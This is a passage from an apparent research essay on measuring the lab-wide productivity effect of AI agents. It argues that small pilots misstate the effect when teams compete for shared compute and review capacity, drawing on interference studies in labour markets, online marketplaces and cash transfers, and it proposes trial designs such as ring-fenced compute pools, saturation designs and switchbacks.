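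Studies can check whether benefits leak to non-users by removing the people most exposed to them. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares researchers in the social and behavioural sciences who used AI for writing with others who did not. It first drops comparison authors who had worked with future AI users before those users adopted AI, and finds productivity gains of about 20% in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 81% in 2025. It then drops everyone linked to an AI user at any time in the study, and the gains rise to 25%, 51% and 88%. We would expect such a rise if some benefits had leaked to collaborators. But authors with fewer links may differ in other ways, and the study doesn't establish how large the leak could be. A lab would struggle to use this method because hardly any of its teams are unconnected to the rest.

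### Gains that depend on reorganising the work

A team in a pilot usually has to work within rules that suit the rest of the lab. Even if it writes code faster, it can't drop a weekly planning meeting or change the review policy for a shared codebase.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half got Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant for email, documents and meetings. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31%, but no less time in meetings, even though they used Copilot most in meetings. People can change how they handle email on their own, but shortening a meeting needs everyone's agreement.

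The explanation is plausible, but the trial couldn't test it properly because it didn't show what happens when a whole team has Copilot. For the median worker, only 11.9% of close coworkers had the tool. Effects did not differ significantly between workers above and below that median, but even in the group above it, an average of only 37% of close coworkers had Copilot. The time to finish documents with several authors fell by 54 hours in that group and by 18 hours in the group below the median, but the difference could be due to chance. Meeting time may also have stayed level because Copilot increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), the companion paper, reports significant increases in meeting time at as many firms as significant decreases.

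The electrification of American factories is the classic case of gains that came only after reorganisation. At first, many firms added electric motors to plants designed for steam, with each motor turning a long shaft that drove a group of machines through belts. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that replacing factories that still worked was often unprofitable. In the 1920s, firms built plants where each machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could make changes without shutting down the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that such gains in output from labour and capital mattered more than the energy saved.

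For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used. From 1919 to 1929, the rate was more than 5%. Electricity already supplied just over half of manufacturing's power in 1919, so wide adoption alone had not been enough to produce the faster growth. A lab could likewise give agents to every team and still have to wait for the larger gain if it kept its old procedures.

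But David and Wright give as much weight to changes in the labour market as to electricity. After mass immigration from Europe ended, wages rose sharply, and employers became more selective and kept workers longer. The timescale may not carry over to AI labs either, since a lab can rewrite its review rules in a week, faster than a factory owner could rebuild a plant.

Economic work on AI suggests why reorganisation might produce a sudden jump. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps. AI can do several consecutive steps, called a chain, before a person checks the final output. If a person does a step in the middle, the chain breaks and someone has to make an extra check.

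An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Each of three steps takes a person five days, while checking AI output takes two days. The AI gets each step right 90% of the time, and any failure means another run and another check. Giving AI only the first step cuts the job from 15 days to 12.2. Giving it the first and third steps cuts the job to 9.4 days, but giving it the first and second cuts it to 7.5, because one check covers both. With all three steps in one chain, the job takes 2.7 days, a speedup of 5.5 compared with 1.2 for one step. If each step belongs to a different team, the lab can't get the larger speedup until all three have agents and agree to drop the checks between them.

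Such a chain needs reliable AI. At a success rate of 50% per step, it would take 16 days, longer than doing the work by hand. The model also assumes that checking the final output takes no more effort when AI did the earlier steps too. This is doubtful in research, where a mistake in preparing data can produce a convincing but false result. The paper's evidence from existing jobs fits its prediction that AI use clusters in neighbouring steps, but doesn't measure how much faster people work.

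Lopopolo's team is a small example of work redesigned around agents. It started in August 2025 with three engineers and an empty codebase, and merged about 1,500 pull requests within five months. Human review was optional, and few checks could block a merge. Lopopolo writes that this would be irresponsible where output is low, but that when agents produce far more than people can read, mistakes are easy to fix and waiting holds up too much work. He estimates that the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. There was no comparison team, and Lopopolo warns that the agents' ability to build features on their own depends on how the team set up its codebase. The team could also change its rules without waiting for the rest of OpenAI, because it controlled its own codebase.

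*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), an experiment with 515 startups, provides better evidence that reorganisation matters. The treated firms learned how other companies had reorganised production around AI. They found 44% more uses for it, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the control firms. The revenue gains were largest at the top of the distribution, so a typical firm may have gained much less. The result suggests that firms can have AI tools and miss much of their value. It also suggests that information can help before everyone has reorganised, so a lab may not have to wait for full rollout to start.

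*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces productivity gains from AI to firm-specific knowledge that workers build up through practice. A short pilot would miss some of that gain, and teams that get the tools later may benefit from what the first teams learned.

### Judging which way the gap is wrong

The correction for unequal compute can include these benefits. Let *b* be the factor by which shared improvements and reorganisation raise every team's output at full rollout. If they help treated and control teams equally during the pilot, they cancel out of the gap, and

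lab-wide speedup = *b* × gap / *r*^0.45

where *r* is the compute of a treated team divided by that of a control team. The gap is too low if *b* is greater than *r*^0.45 and too high if it is smaller. With equal quotas, *r* is 1, so any net shared benefit makes the gap too low. If treated teams have twice the compute, *b* has to exceed 1.37. If they have four times as much, it has to exceed 1.87, which means that shared code, better support and new ways of working would have to raise every team's output by 87% just to make up for the compute that treated teams can no longer take from others.

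For strong agents in a lab where chips move freely, the gap is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, at least in the first months. A lab can measure the compute advantage directly from job records, but nobody has measured a shared benefit of 87% in an AI lab. The likelihood is different for a modest tool, for teams with fixed quotas, or over a period long enough to redesign the work. The formula also applies only if the pilot measures working speed. If the pilot counts finished projects in a sequential process, the gap may be close to 1 whatever the values of *b* and *r*.

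The control teams' output alone can't settle the direction, since lost compute and better shared code can cancel out. These observations are more useful:

| Where to look | Signs that the gap is too high | Signs that the gap is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | Treated teams' share of chips rose during the pilot, and control teams' jobs wait longer | Quotas held, or treated teams used chips that would have been idle |
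| Handovers | Teams work independently, and the first to get tools were those the tools suit best | Treated teams finish early and then wait for teams without tools |
| Shared code and findings | Control teams spend time repairing agents' code | Control teams regularly use treated teams' fixes, tools and results |
| Support and review | Reviewers have little spare capacity and no plan to expand it | Control teams get help sooner because treated teams ask for less |
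| Working rules | The pilot had exemptions that the lab won't extend to everyone | Treated teams still follow rules that the lab plans to change at full rollout |

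## Learning from programmes and products that were tested small and then scaled

The corrections for compute, review and shared benefits come mostly from models of a lab, with little data from real rollouts to check them against. Economists and online marketplaces have also had to deal with small trials that misstate the effect at full scale. In a few cases they have estimated both the effect a small trial would show and the effect once everyone else has responded. The small-trial figure ranged from more than eleven times too high to 13% too low.

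### Competing for the same jobs or goods

In 2007, France's labour ministry began paying private agencies to help young graduates find work. Each caseworker had about 30 clients, compared with 120 in the ordinary service. A common criticism of such programmes is that, if the number of jobs is fixed, a person who gets help takes a job from somebody who doesn't.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested this in 235 areas with nearly 30,000 job seekers. They sorted the areas into groups of five similar ones and drew lots for the share of eligible people in each area who would be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). They then drew lots within each area to choose those people. In the 0% areas, neither the job seekers nor their competitors got help, which gave the study a comparison group that an ordinary trial lacks.

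*Job Placement and Displacement* (2013), from the research centre J-PAL, summarises the results. After eight months, people offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people in the same area who weren't, and this is the effect an ordinary trial within those areas would have found. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than people in the 0% areas, where nobody was offered help. An offer therefore improved a person's chances by only 0.4 points compared with no programme, a difference that could easily be chance.

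The estimates are too noisy to tell complete displacement from partial displacement. If the number of jobs were fixed, gains and losses within an area would cancel out. With help for half the job seekers, a gap of 2.5 points would mean a gain of 1.25 for that half and a loss of 1.25 for the other. The estimated loss of 2.1 is larger, so taken literally the programme reduced the number of young graduates with long-term jobs, but sampling error is a likelier explanation. In preliminary slides from March 2012, which measured jobs after six months, Crépon and colleagues estimated the loss at 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.1. They also roughly calculated that about twice as many jobs were found through the programme as were lost.

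Only 35% of people offered the programme enrolled. The rest got no extra help but still faced better-prepared competitors. If displacement set everyone back by the same 2.1 points, as the researchers assume, those who enrolled ended up about 5 points ahead of where they would have been without the programme, and those who declined ended up 2.1 points behind. In a lab, a team that has agents but rarely uses them could lose chips just as a control team does, even though the analyst counts it as treated.

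This case is the closest here to teams competing for a fixed stock of chips. Untreated people lose because treated people reach a limited stock first, and comparing the two groups counts that loss as part of the benefit. But moving jobs between applicants adds little overall, because an employer gets one worker whichever applicant wins the job, while moving chips between teams can add more. In the Cobb-Douglas example where compute follows the work, the lab's total output rose by 36% even though the control teams lost 22% of theirs. A net gain near zero would carry over only to a lab where extra labour can't make up for missing compute at all.

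The timing also differs. The French gains had disappeared after 12 months. A job seeker needs only one job, so people without help can catch up. But a team can use extra chips every month, so a lab has no reason to expect the gap between its treated and control teams to close by itself.

Online marketplaces run many more experiments than governments do, and they have found the same kind of error. Wang, an engineer at eBay, writes in *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace* that tests on the site usually rely on the assumption that treating one customer doesn't affect another. The assumption fails when customers want the same items. Holtz cites Blake and Coey's (2014) study of an eBay experiment with marketing emails as evidence of interference between test and control groups. If an email prompts someone to bid on an item, a customer in the control group may lose the auction.

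*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025), which later reviewed this literature, reports that Blake and Coey found an ordinary analysis could overstate an effect by up to 100%. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2020) likewise states that the bias is sometimes as large as the effect itself.

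Invented numbers show how a twofold error can arise. Suppose each half of eBay's customers would buy 1,000 items without any emails. One half gets the emails and buys 1,075, while the other half finds fewer items left and buys 975. The measured effect is 100 items. If everyone gets the emails, each half buys 1,050, so the true effect is 50. Holtz and colleagues use a simple formula that covers this case:

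outcome = baseline + β × own treatment + γ × share of competitors treated

Own treatment is 1 for a treated customer and 0 for a control customer. The trial measures β, which is 100 here. Full rollout yields β + γ, which is 50 because γ is −50.

A lab that lets teams bid for chips would have the same problem as eBay. *Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments*, a 2016 paper on advertising, argues that interference is unavoidable when an auction has some bidders in treatment and others in control. The lab differs from eBay in other ways. Sellers can list more items when demand rises, whereas a lab's compute budget may not change until the next quarter. A purchase is also the outcome eBay wants, while chips are an input that one team may use better than another.

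Holtz and colleagues measured the bias directly on Airbnb. Over six days in March 2019, they ran two experiments at once on 2.6 million listings, with a higher guest fee on some listings than on others. They first grouped listings that the same guests tended to look at, with at most 1,000 per group. In a quarter of the groups, they randomly assigned a fee level to each listing separately. In the rest, they randomly assigned one fee level to each whole group, so a guest comparing similar places would mostly see the same level of fees.

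When each listing was randomized separately, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. When listings were randomized in groups, the apparent reduction was 0.277, which is about 20% smaller (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 29%). Randomizing listings separately therefore overstated the loss by about 25%, and probably by more, because guests also compare listings from different groups.

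The likely cause is that guests who saw a mixture of fees chose the cheaper places, so control listings gained bookings that treated listings lost. Hosts copying one another can't explain much of it, because only 21% of hosts had looked at anyone else's listing in their area in the previous month. A control team in a lab could similarly lose chips without knowing that another team has agents.

Airbnb's fee hurt the treated listings and a lab's agents help the treated teams, but in both cases competition makes the gap between treated and untreated groups overstate the effect. The more important difference is that Airbnb could find groups of listings that compete mostly among themselves, while a lab whose teams all share one pool of chips has no such groups.

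Interference can be hard to detect when few of the people offered a treatment use it. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the Airbnb work, illustrates this with a second experiment, which the researchers had to analyse by who was eligible for the treatment, whether or not they used it. A lab that counts every team with access to agents as treated may have the same difficulty.

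### Scarcity and slack

If competition for a limited stock causes the error, the error should be larger where the stock is scarcer. The French results fit this. In extremely competitive job markets, job seekers who were not offered the programme were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than their counterparts in areas with no programme, compared with 2.1 points overall. Crépon and colleagues also found more displacement in weak labour markets.

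Airbnb's results suggest the same pattern, but less clearly. Hosts compete for guests, so when guests are scarce, a booking for one listing often takes one from another. This happens less where listings are scarce, because nearly all of them fill up anyway. Interference accounted for about 29% of the measured effect in areas with fewer guests per available night and 12% in areas with more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

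Those percentages also make the contrast look stronger than it is. The interference was almost the same in both kinds of area, at 0.056 and 0.059 bookings per listing. It was a larger share of the total where guests were scarce because the fee had a smaller effect there, reducing bookings by 0.140 compared with 0.433. So the Airbnb results are good evidence that interference exists but only weak evidence about how it changes with scarcity.

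A cash programme in rural Kenya shows what can happen at the other extreme, where shared resources have spare capacity. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, worked with the charity GiveDirectly in 653 villages. They randomly assigned larger areas to a high or a low group, then chose two thirds of the villages in high areas and one third in low areas to receive cash. In the chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof, a sign of poverty, received about $1,000 in three payments. About a third of households qualified. In the peak year, the payments equalled about 16% of the treated areas' economic output.

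About 18 months after the start, recipients were spending $294 a year more than similar households in villages without the programme, in dollars adjusted for local prices. This figure slightly understates the effect because the other villages also benefited. Egger and colleagues estimate the total effect at $339 after including money that reached recipients through nearby villages. Households that received nothing from GiveDirectly were spending $335 more than they otherwise would have, an increase of 13%.

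A researcher who compared the increase among recipients with the increase among non-recipients would have found a difference of $4 and might have concluded that the cash did almost nothing. The margins of error on both figures exceed $200, so the two increases are this close partly by luck. Recipients had probably also gained more in the months just after the payments, before most of the surveys. Even so, the comparison would clearly have understated the effect of the cash, because non-recipients gained too, mainly because local businesses sold more and paid out more in wages. Each dollar of aid led to about $2.50 of local economic activity.

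Surprisingly, average prices rose by only 0.1% despite so much new spending, and by less than 1% even when the most money was arriving. Businesses sold more without much new investment, and people did not work noticeably longer hours. Egger and colleagues suggest that many businesses had slack, meaning capacity they were paying for but not using. The typical shop or workshop had one worker, the owner, and the average business outside farming saw 1.9 customers an hour. A mill owner who spends much of the day waiting for grain can serve another customer at little extra cost and without making anyone else wait longer.

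Egger and colleagues call this explanation plausible but speculative. They didn't vary the amount of slack, so the study can't show what would have happened if shops had been busy. Economic theory suggests that prices would then have risen more, including for non-recipients.

These businesses most resemble a lab's under-used support team or a cluster with idle chips, and are a poor match for a research cluster with a long queue. The source of the money also matters. Donors outside the area paid for the transfers, so nobody in the villages had to give anything up. The same would be true of a lab that bought extra chips to run its agents, but not of one whose agents took chips away from experiments.

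We can also infer only a limited amount from the Kenyan gains about benefits to control teams. In Kenya, neighbours earned the money that recipients spent, but a treated team that uses more of the lab's chips doesn't pay the control teams for them. Gains from shared code or findings work differently, and a lab would need separate evidence for them. The Kenyan results support the narrower claim that slack can prevent treated units from harming others.

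### Returns that fall as more people join

A small trial can mislead even if its control group loses nothing, as with Keheala, the tuberculosis programme. Heckman, Lochner and Taber (*General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, 1998) used a model of the US economy to simulate a tax-funded $500 increase in college tuition subsidies. College enrolment rose by 5.3% with wages held fixed, as in a typical evaluation, but by only 0.46% when wages could adjust.

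A subsidy for a few hundred students doesn't affect the pay of graduates in general. A national subsidy produces many more graduates, which lowers their wages relative to those of people who stopped at high school. College is then worth less, so many people the subsidy would have attracted don't go. The paper's table of results implies that the subsidy would attract about 237 in every 10,000 people to college if wages were fixed, but about 24 if wages could adjust. In the second case, about 3 others who would otherwise have gone to college would no longer go.

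A rough formula shows why the two answers are so far apart:

actual rise = rise at fixed wages / (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the percentage by which the fall in graduate wages would reduce enrolment for every 1% rise in enrolment. To get from 5.3% to 0.46%, *k* has to be about 10.5, if we attribute the effect of the tax to *k* as well. Enrolment is very sensitive to pay in this model, so a small fall in graduate wages cancels most of the subsidy's effect. The formula also describes a lab's queue if teams submit fewer jobs when the wait gets longer. Suppose agents would double how many experiments teams want to run at the old waiting time. If every 1% increase in jobs lengthens the wait enough to reduce submissions by 1%, *k* is 1 and the number of jobs rises by 50% instead of doubling.

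Among people the subsidy attracted, college raised earnings after ten years of work by about 29% at fixed wages and still 28% after wages adjusted. An evaluator could therefore have measured the value of college to a new student almost perfectly and still been wrong by a factor of more than ten about how many students the policy would attract. A lab can make a similar mistake by treating researcher uplift as the lab-wide speedup.

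Heckman and colleagues also simulated a subsidy ten times as large, and the results show why people who don't change their behaviour make a poor control group. Those who would never attend college gained about $9,500 in lifetime earnings because workers like them became scarcer, but they paid almost exactly that much more in tax. Those who would have attended anyway lost about $7,700 in earnings, before counting the higher taxes. An analyst who used either group as a control would have mistaken an effect of the subsidy for an unrelated trend.

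A lab resembles the tuition case because extra labour becomes less valuable when the stock of chips is fixed. But the tuition figures count people who choose to enrol, whereas a lab can give agents to every team, whether or not the teams expect to gain. The elevenfold error concerns enrolment, so it doesn't justify dividing a measured speedup by eleven.

This result also comes from a simulation, and it depends heavily on what the model assumes people expect. If students foresee the fall in graduate wages, enrolment hardly rises even in the short run, but if they assume that today's wages will last, the short-run increase is much closer to 5.3%. A lab could likewise see a burst of new experiments just after a rollout, before teams have learned how long the new queue is.

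### Which conditions make the error large

The table compares the estimate that ignores other people's responses with the one that at least partly accounts for them. For eBay, it uses the upper end of the reported bias and sets the corrected effect to 1.

| Case | Small-scale estimate | After allowing for responses | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuition subsidy, United States (simulation) | 5.3% more enrolment | 0.46% more | 9% |
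| Help for job seekers, France | 2.5 points more likely to have a job | 0.4 points | 16% |
| Marketing emails, eBay | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Higher guest fee, Airbnb | 0.345 fewer bookings | 0.277 fewer | at most 80% |
| Cash transfers, Kenya | $294 more spending | $339 more | 115% |

A lab can't use these percentages to discount its own results, because they measure different outcomes, none of which is research. Researchers are also more likely to study interference where they expect to find it, so these cases may well exaggerate the usual size of the error.

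The pattern does carry over. A small trial overstates the full effect most when the shared resource is fixed, people already use nearly all of it, and treated units take it from control units. The French job markets with the strongest competition came closest to meeting all three conditions. In Kenya, local businesses could apparently serve more customers, so the small-scale comparison slightly understated the full effect.

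Idle chips can make a lab's pilot misleading even when the pilot doesn't harm the control teams. Suppose the forty teams use 7,000 chips and another 525, about 7% of the total, are idle. Ten teams get a modest tool with a researcher uplift of 1.3. Each wants 1.3 times its old allocation of 175 chips, so together they take all 525 idle ones. The treated teams now produce 1.3 times as much as before, and the control teams' output is unchanged.

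When all forty teams have the tool, they want a total of 2,100 extra chips, but only 525 are idle. That gives each team 7.5% more compute, and the lab-wide speedup in the Cobb-Douglas model is 1.19. The pilot's speedup of 1.3 would have held across the lab only if 2,100 chips, or 23% of the lab's total, had been idle before the rollout.

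## Designing a trial that predicts the lab-wide effect

A lab can divide its chips into one pool for people with AI agents and another for people without them, which nobody could do with the jobs in a French town for people with and without help. The lab can also give agents to a different share of each group, switch the agents on and off for everyone, or change teams' compute quotas and measure how their output responds. Separate pools are the most practical of these designs, and all of them assume a fixed compute budget.

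### Separate pools of chips and reviewers

Ring-fenced compute is compute reserved for one group of teams, which no other group can use. A lab can build a trial around it in four steps:

1. Divide the teams into two groups by lot, keeping teams that hand work to one another in the same group.
2. Give each group chips and reviewers in proportion to its number of teams.
3. Run both groups for a few weeks without the agents, to check that they are about equally productive and that dividing the lab hasn't slowed it down.
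4. Give one group the agents, run them on that group's chips, and compare output per team.

In the forty-team lab, the treated and control groups could each have twenty teams and a separate pool of 3,500 chips. A treated team would then have an average of 175 chips, the same as after full rollout. With an uplift of four, treated teams would produce 2.14 times as much as control teams, which is the lab-wide speedup at a fixed budget. If all the teams instead drew on one pool and chips followed the work, the measured ratio would be 4.0.

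This is less restrictive than giving every team its own quota, because chips can still move between teams within a group. The lab has to enforce only one boundary between groups instead of forty team quotas.

The idea comes from online advertising. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2020) describes how LinkedIn tests changes to its advertising system. In one example, an advertiser has a budget of $100 and already spends all of it, so a better method of choosing who sees the ads can't raise that spending. But if LinkedIn tried the method on half its members, the advertiser would spend more on that half and less on the other, and the method would appear to bring in more money.

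To prevent this, LinkedIn randomly divides its members into two halves and splits every advertiser's budget between them. It runs a separate copy of each advertising campaign in each half, so that neither copy can spend the other's money, and makes the change in only one half. Liu and colleagues found that tests without the split typically overestimated effects by one to two times.

The method relies on a "stable system", meaning that a market with half the members and half the money must behave, on average, like the whole market. This assumption is reasonable with millions of members but becomes less reliable as the market shrinks. A lab has only a few dozen teams, and two of its shared resources are hard to divide.

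Dividing a lab's chips between groups limits the size of the experiments each group can run. A group with 1,750 chips can't run an experiment that needs 3,000, although the undivided lab could. Equal groups of 3,500 chips reduce this problem. For experiments that need more than 3,500, the lab could set aside a third pool of chips and give each group the same amount of time on it.

Review staff are the other shared resource to divide among teams. In the earlier example, four teams shared reviewers who could handle 10 changes a day. One treated team doubled its output and merged twice as many changes as a control team, but the lab-wide speedup was only 1.67. If the treated team had a quarter of the reviewers to itself, it would send 3 changes a day and merge 2.5. Control teams would still merge 1.5 each, so the trial would give the correct ratio of 1.67.

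But small groups of reviewers are slower even before anyone has agents. By the same queue formula, a change takes a quarter of a day to clear review when all the reviewers work together, a third of a day in the three-team group, and a full day in the one-team group. With two teams in each group, it takes half a day in both, so the comparison is fair, although both groups are slower than the undivided lab. This is another reason to prefer equal groups. The lab would see the delay in the weeks without agents.

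Ring-fencing removes a bias, but a small trial is still imprecise. Suppose one team often produces 1.6 times as much as another for reasons unrelated to agents (a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm of output). With twenty teams in each group, a measured speedup of 2.14 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 2.9. If comparing each team with its own past output halves that standard deviation, the interval narrows to about 1.8 to 2.5. Assigning linked teams to the same group widens it again, because the lab then randomizes perhaps ten clusters of teams instead of forty separate teams.

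Treated teams can also end up using the control group's compute. If they borrow a tenth of its chips, each treated team has about 193 chips and each control team about 158, and the gap rises from 2.14 to 2.35. The lab can correct for this using the formula for unequal compute, as long as its job records show who used the borrowed chips.

Code and findings are harder to keep within a team than chips and reviewers, and a lab would harm itself by trying. The gap in output between treated and control teams will therefore still leave out any benefit that the control teams share. But that benefit is easier to detect when control teams keep their chips and reviewers, because a rise in their output beyond its usual growth then probably comes from the treated teams' work.

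As with equal quotas, the main drawback is that the lab loses about 5% of its output while the trial lasts, whether a quarter or half of the teams have agents.

### Several pools with different treated shares

With two pools, a lab can compare giving agents to nobody with giving them to everybody. A saturation design adds pools in which only some teams have agents, so the lab can measure how quickly the benefit shrinks as more teams compete for chips. The lab can also use this design to learn from a partial rollout before it equips everyone.

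Hudgens and Halloran (2008) worked out the statistics of such designs for vaccine trials. Researchers randomize twice, as in the French study of job seekers. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that they can do this because vaccines go to individuals, even when the trial compares whole groups. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* states that the design works on the condition that people in different groups have no contact.

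For a lab, the equivalent condition is that chips never move between pools. Suppose the lab forms five pools of eight teams with 1,400 chips each. Two pools get no agents, and in the other three, 25%, 50% and 100% of teams get them. Within each pool, chips go to the teams that have work to run. The table shows what the Cobb-Douglas model predicts if the pools stay closed, and if all five actually share one queue. Output per team is set to 1 before the trial.

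| Treated share of the pool | Output per team, closed pools | Output per team, shared queue | Shared queue, relative to the 0% pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 1.66 | 1.81 | 2.50 |
| 100% | 2.14 | 2.90 | 4.00 |

With a shared queue, the fully treated pool takes chips from the others, and comparing it with the untreated pools gives 4.0, the same misleading figure as an ordinary pilot. The last column also rises in a straight line, as it would if teams didn't compete. So if a lab expects its teams to compete for chips, a straight line is a reason to check its job records for leaks between pools.

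With closed pools, the lab can fit a curve to the results. In the Cobb-Douglas model, the output per team in a pool is

(1 − *p* + *ps*)^*a*

where *a* is the exponent on labour. The lab first estimates *s* by comparing treated and control teams inside a mixed pool, where the gap is 4.0. It then finds the exponent that fits the pool's output. At a treated share of 25%, the expression in brackets is 1.75, and an output of 1.36 requires an exponent of 0.55. At 50%, the expression is 2.5, and an output of 1.66 again requires 0.55. The forecast for full rollout is therefore 4^0.55, or 2.14, and the fully treated pool provides a check.

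The exponents will differ if the formula is wrong. When compute is harder to replace (σ = 0.5), the three outputs are 1.31, 1.49 and 1.70, and the same calculation gives exponents of 0.48, 0.44 and 0.38. The 25% pool alone would predict a speedup of 1.95, which is too high but closer than the 2.23 from a straight line. An exponent that falls as the treated share rises is a sign that full rollout will produce a smaller speedup than the partial rollouts predict.

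Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, define a total causal effect that combines the gains and losses within a group:

total effect = *p* × effect on treated + (1 − *p*) × effect on untreated

Both effects are relative to groups where nobody is treated. In the 25% pool, treated teams gain 2.11 and control teams lose 0.22, so the total effect is 0.25 × 2.11 − 0.75 × 0.22, or 0.36. Baird and colleagues call an effect diversionary when treated people gain partly at the expense of untreated people. One of their examples is a workshop that helps some researchers write better grant applications. If total funding is fixed, the workshop may change who gets the money without increasing the amount.

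They also show how much the extra pools reduce precision. I used their formula to compare five pools of eight teams with two pools of twenty, for the effect of treating a whole pool. If teams in the same pool have nothing else in common, the standard error is 0.43 times the standard deviation of a team's output with five pools, and 0.32 times with two. The five-pool estimate is less certain because that trial has only eight fully treated teams.

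The advantage of two large pools almost disappears if results are even slightly correlated between teams in the same pool, for instance because their part of the cluster breaks down for a week. With a correlation of 0.1, the figures are 0.56 and 0.54. A trial with only two pools also can't separate the effect of the agents from chance events that affect a whole pool, however many teams it has.

To measure how the output of treated and control teams changes with the share of teams treated, Baird and colleagues recommend testing two shares equally far from 50%. These are about 15% and 85% when outcomes within a group are uncorrelated, and further apart when they are correlated. With pools of eight teams, that means treating one team in some pools and seven in others. Testing whether the relationship is nonlinear requires three shares between 0% and 100%.

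A lab probably couldn't measure the bend well. At a treated share of 50%, the two formulas predict outputs of 1.66 and 1.49, which differ by only about one standard error with pools this small, even if the lab adjusts for past output. The French study had 235 areas, but in a lab with five pools, the intermediate shares are useful mainly for detecting leaks and large surprises.

### Switching the whole lab on and off

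If a lab can't divide its chips, it can run a switchback experiment, in which a coin flip decides whether the whole lab or nobody has agents in each period. Teams with agents never compete for chips with teams without them, so each period shows the lab at either full rollout or none.

*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) uses the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new way of setting fares. Drivers under the old and new methods would compete for the same passengers, so the company switches the whole city between methods at once. The main difficulty is carryover, the effect of one period's treatment on later periods. In ride-hailing, the effect of a temporary price rise usually fades within an hour or two.

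A lab's experiments can take weeks, so agents may prepare an experiment in a week when they are on, and its results may arrive in a week when they are off. Suppose the lab turns agents on or off at random each week, and half of each week's output comes from work done the week before. If the true speedup is 2.14, output averages 1.86 in weeks with agents and 1.29 in weeks without them, where 1 is the weekly output of a lab that never uses agents. The measured speedup is then only 1.44. If all the output arrived a week late, the measured speedup would be 1.0.

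To avoid this error, Bojinov and colleagues count a period only if the treatment stayed the same long enough beforehand. They find that it is best to flip a coin about once per carryover length, with the first and last stretches twice as long. For a twelve-week trial with a two-week carryover, the lab would flip a coin at the start of weeks 1, 5, 7 and 9. With only four flips, there is a one-in-eight chance that all come up the same, which would leave nothing to compare.

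Bojinov and colleagues suggest making a trial more than 100 times as long as the carryover, at least when the experimenters must also estimate the carryover's length from the data. That is a little over eight days for a two-hour carryover and nearly four years for a two-week one. Detecting a large effect requires fewer periods, but even twenty two-week periods would take 40 weeks.

A lab gets different models and more chips over time, which makes it hard to compare results from different periods. Wager and Xu (2019), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, explain why adding participants doesn't solve this problem. If it rains on one day and not on the next, demand for rides changes across the whole city, and the change can hide the effect of a new payment to drivers. This is just as true in a larger city, because the weather still affects everyone. In a lab, the release of a better model halfway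 through the trial could similarly affect every team.

LinkedIn's experience suggests this loss of precision can be severe. Liu and colleagues considered effects large enough for a split-budget test to detect 80% of the time. Switchback tests detected them only 5.1% of the time in one marketplace and 5.2% in another, barely more than the false-positive rate of a test at the usual 5% significance level.

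Some carryover in a lab never fades, because code that agents wrote and infrastructure they improved keep working after the lab switches the agents off. Teams may also postpone difficult work until the agents return, which makes the weeks without them look less productive than they would in a lab that never had agents. Keeping the schedule secret helps only a little, since everyone knows the agents will probably be back soon.

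If the lab has several closed pools, it can switch them at different times, so that a new model or a delivery of chips affects treated and control pools alike. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) describes a version that randomizes each unit separately. *Minimax Optimal Design with Spillover and Carryover Effects* (2025) considers units that affect one another, and finds that the single-unit schedule from Bojinov and colleagues is still the best in some cases. More pools would make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't shorten an experiment that takes two weeks.

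Switchbacks are more promising for outcomes that respond quickly. Within days, a lab could measure how many more jobs its teams submit when everyone has agents, and how much longer those jobs wait. This would show whether the queue the lab fears forms, though it wouldn't measure research progress.

### Varying quotas and calculating the rest

A lab may be unwilling to withdraw agents from anyone or to divide its chips for months. It could instead run an ordinary pilot, separately measure how much teams' output depends on compute, and use both results to calculate the effect of full rollout.

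Wager and Xu developed this approach for marketplaces with thousands of suppliers. The company raises or lowers each supplier's pay by a small random amount and measures how many more suppliers choose to work at the higher rate. This difference would overstate the effect of raising everyone's pay, because more suppliers would then work and each would get fewer customers. But if suppliers affect one another only through the total number at work, the company can use a model of how customers are matched with suppliers to calculate the correction, without changing anyone's pay by much.

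A lab can do the equivalent by changing each team's chip quota by a small random amount. In the running example, a team with 10% more chips produces 4.4% more and a team with 10% fewer produces 4.6% less, which implies a compute exponent of 0.45. The lab can then use the measured exponent, instead of Greenblatt's judgement, to correct an ordinary pilot for unequal compute. The exponents he considers plausible give lab-wide speedups from 1.52 to 2.64, so this measurement could settle most of the disagreement about the size of the correction.

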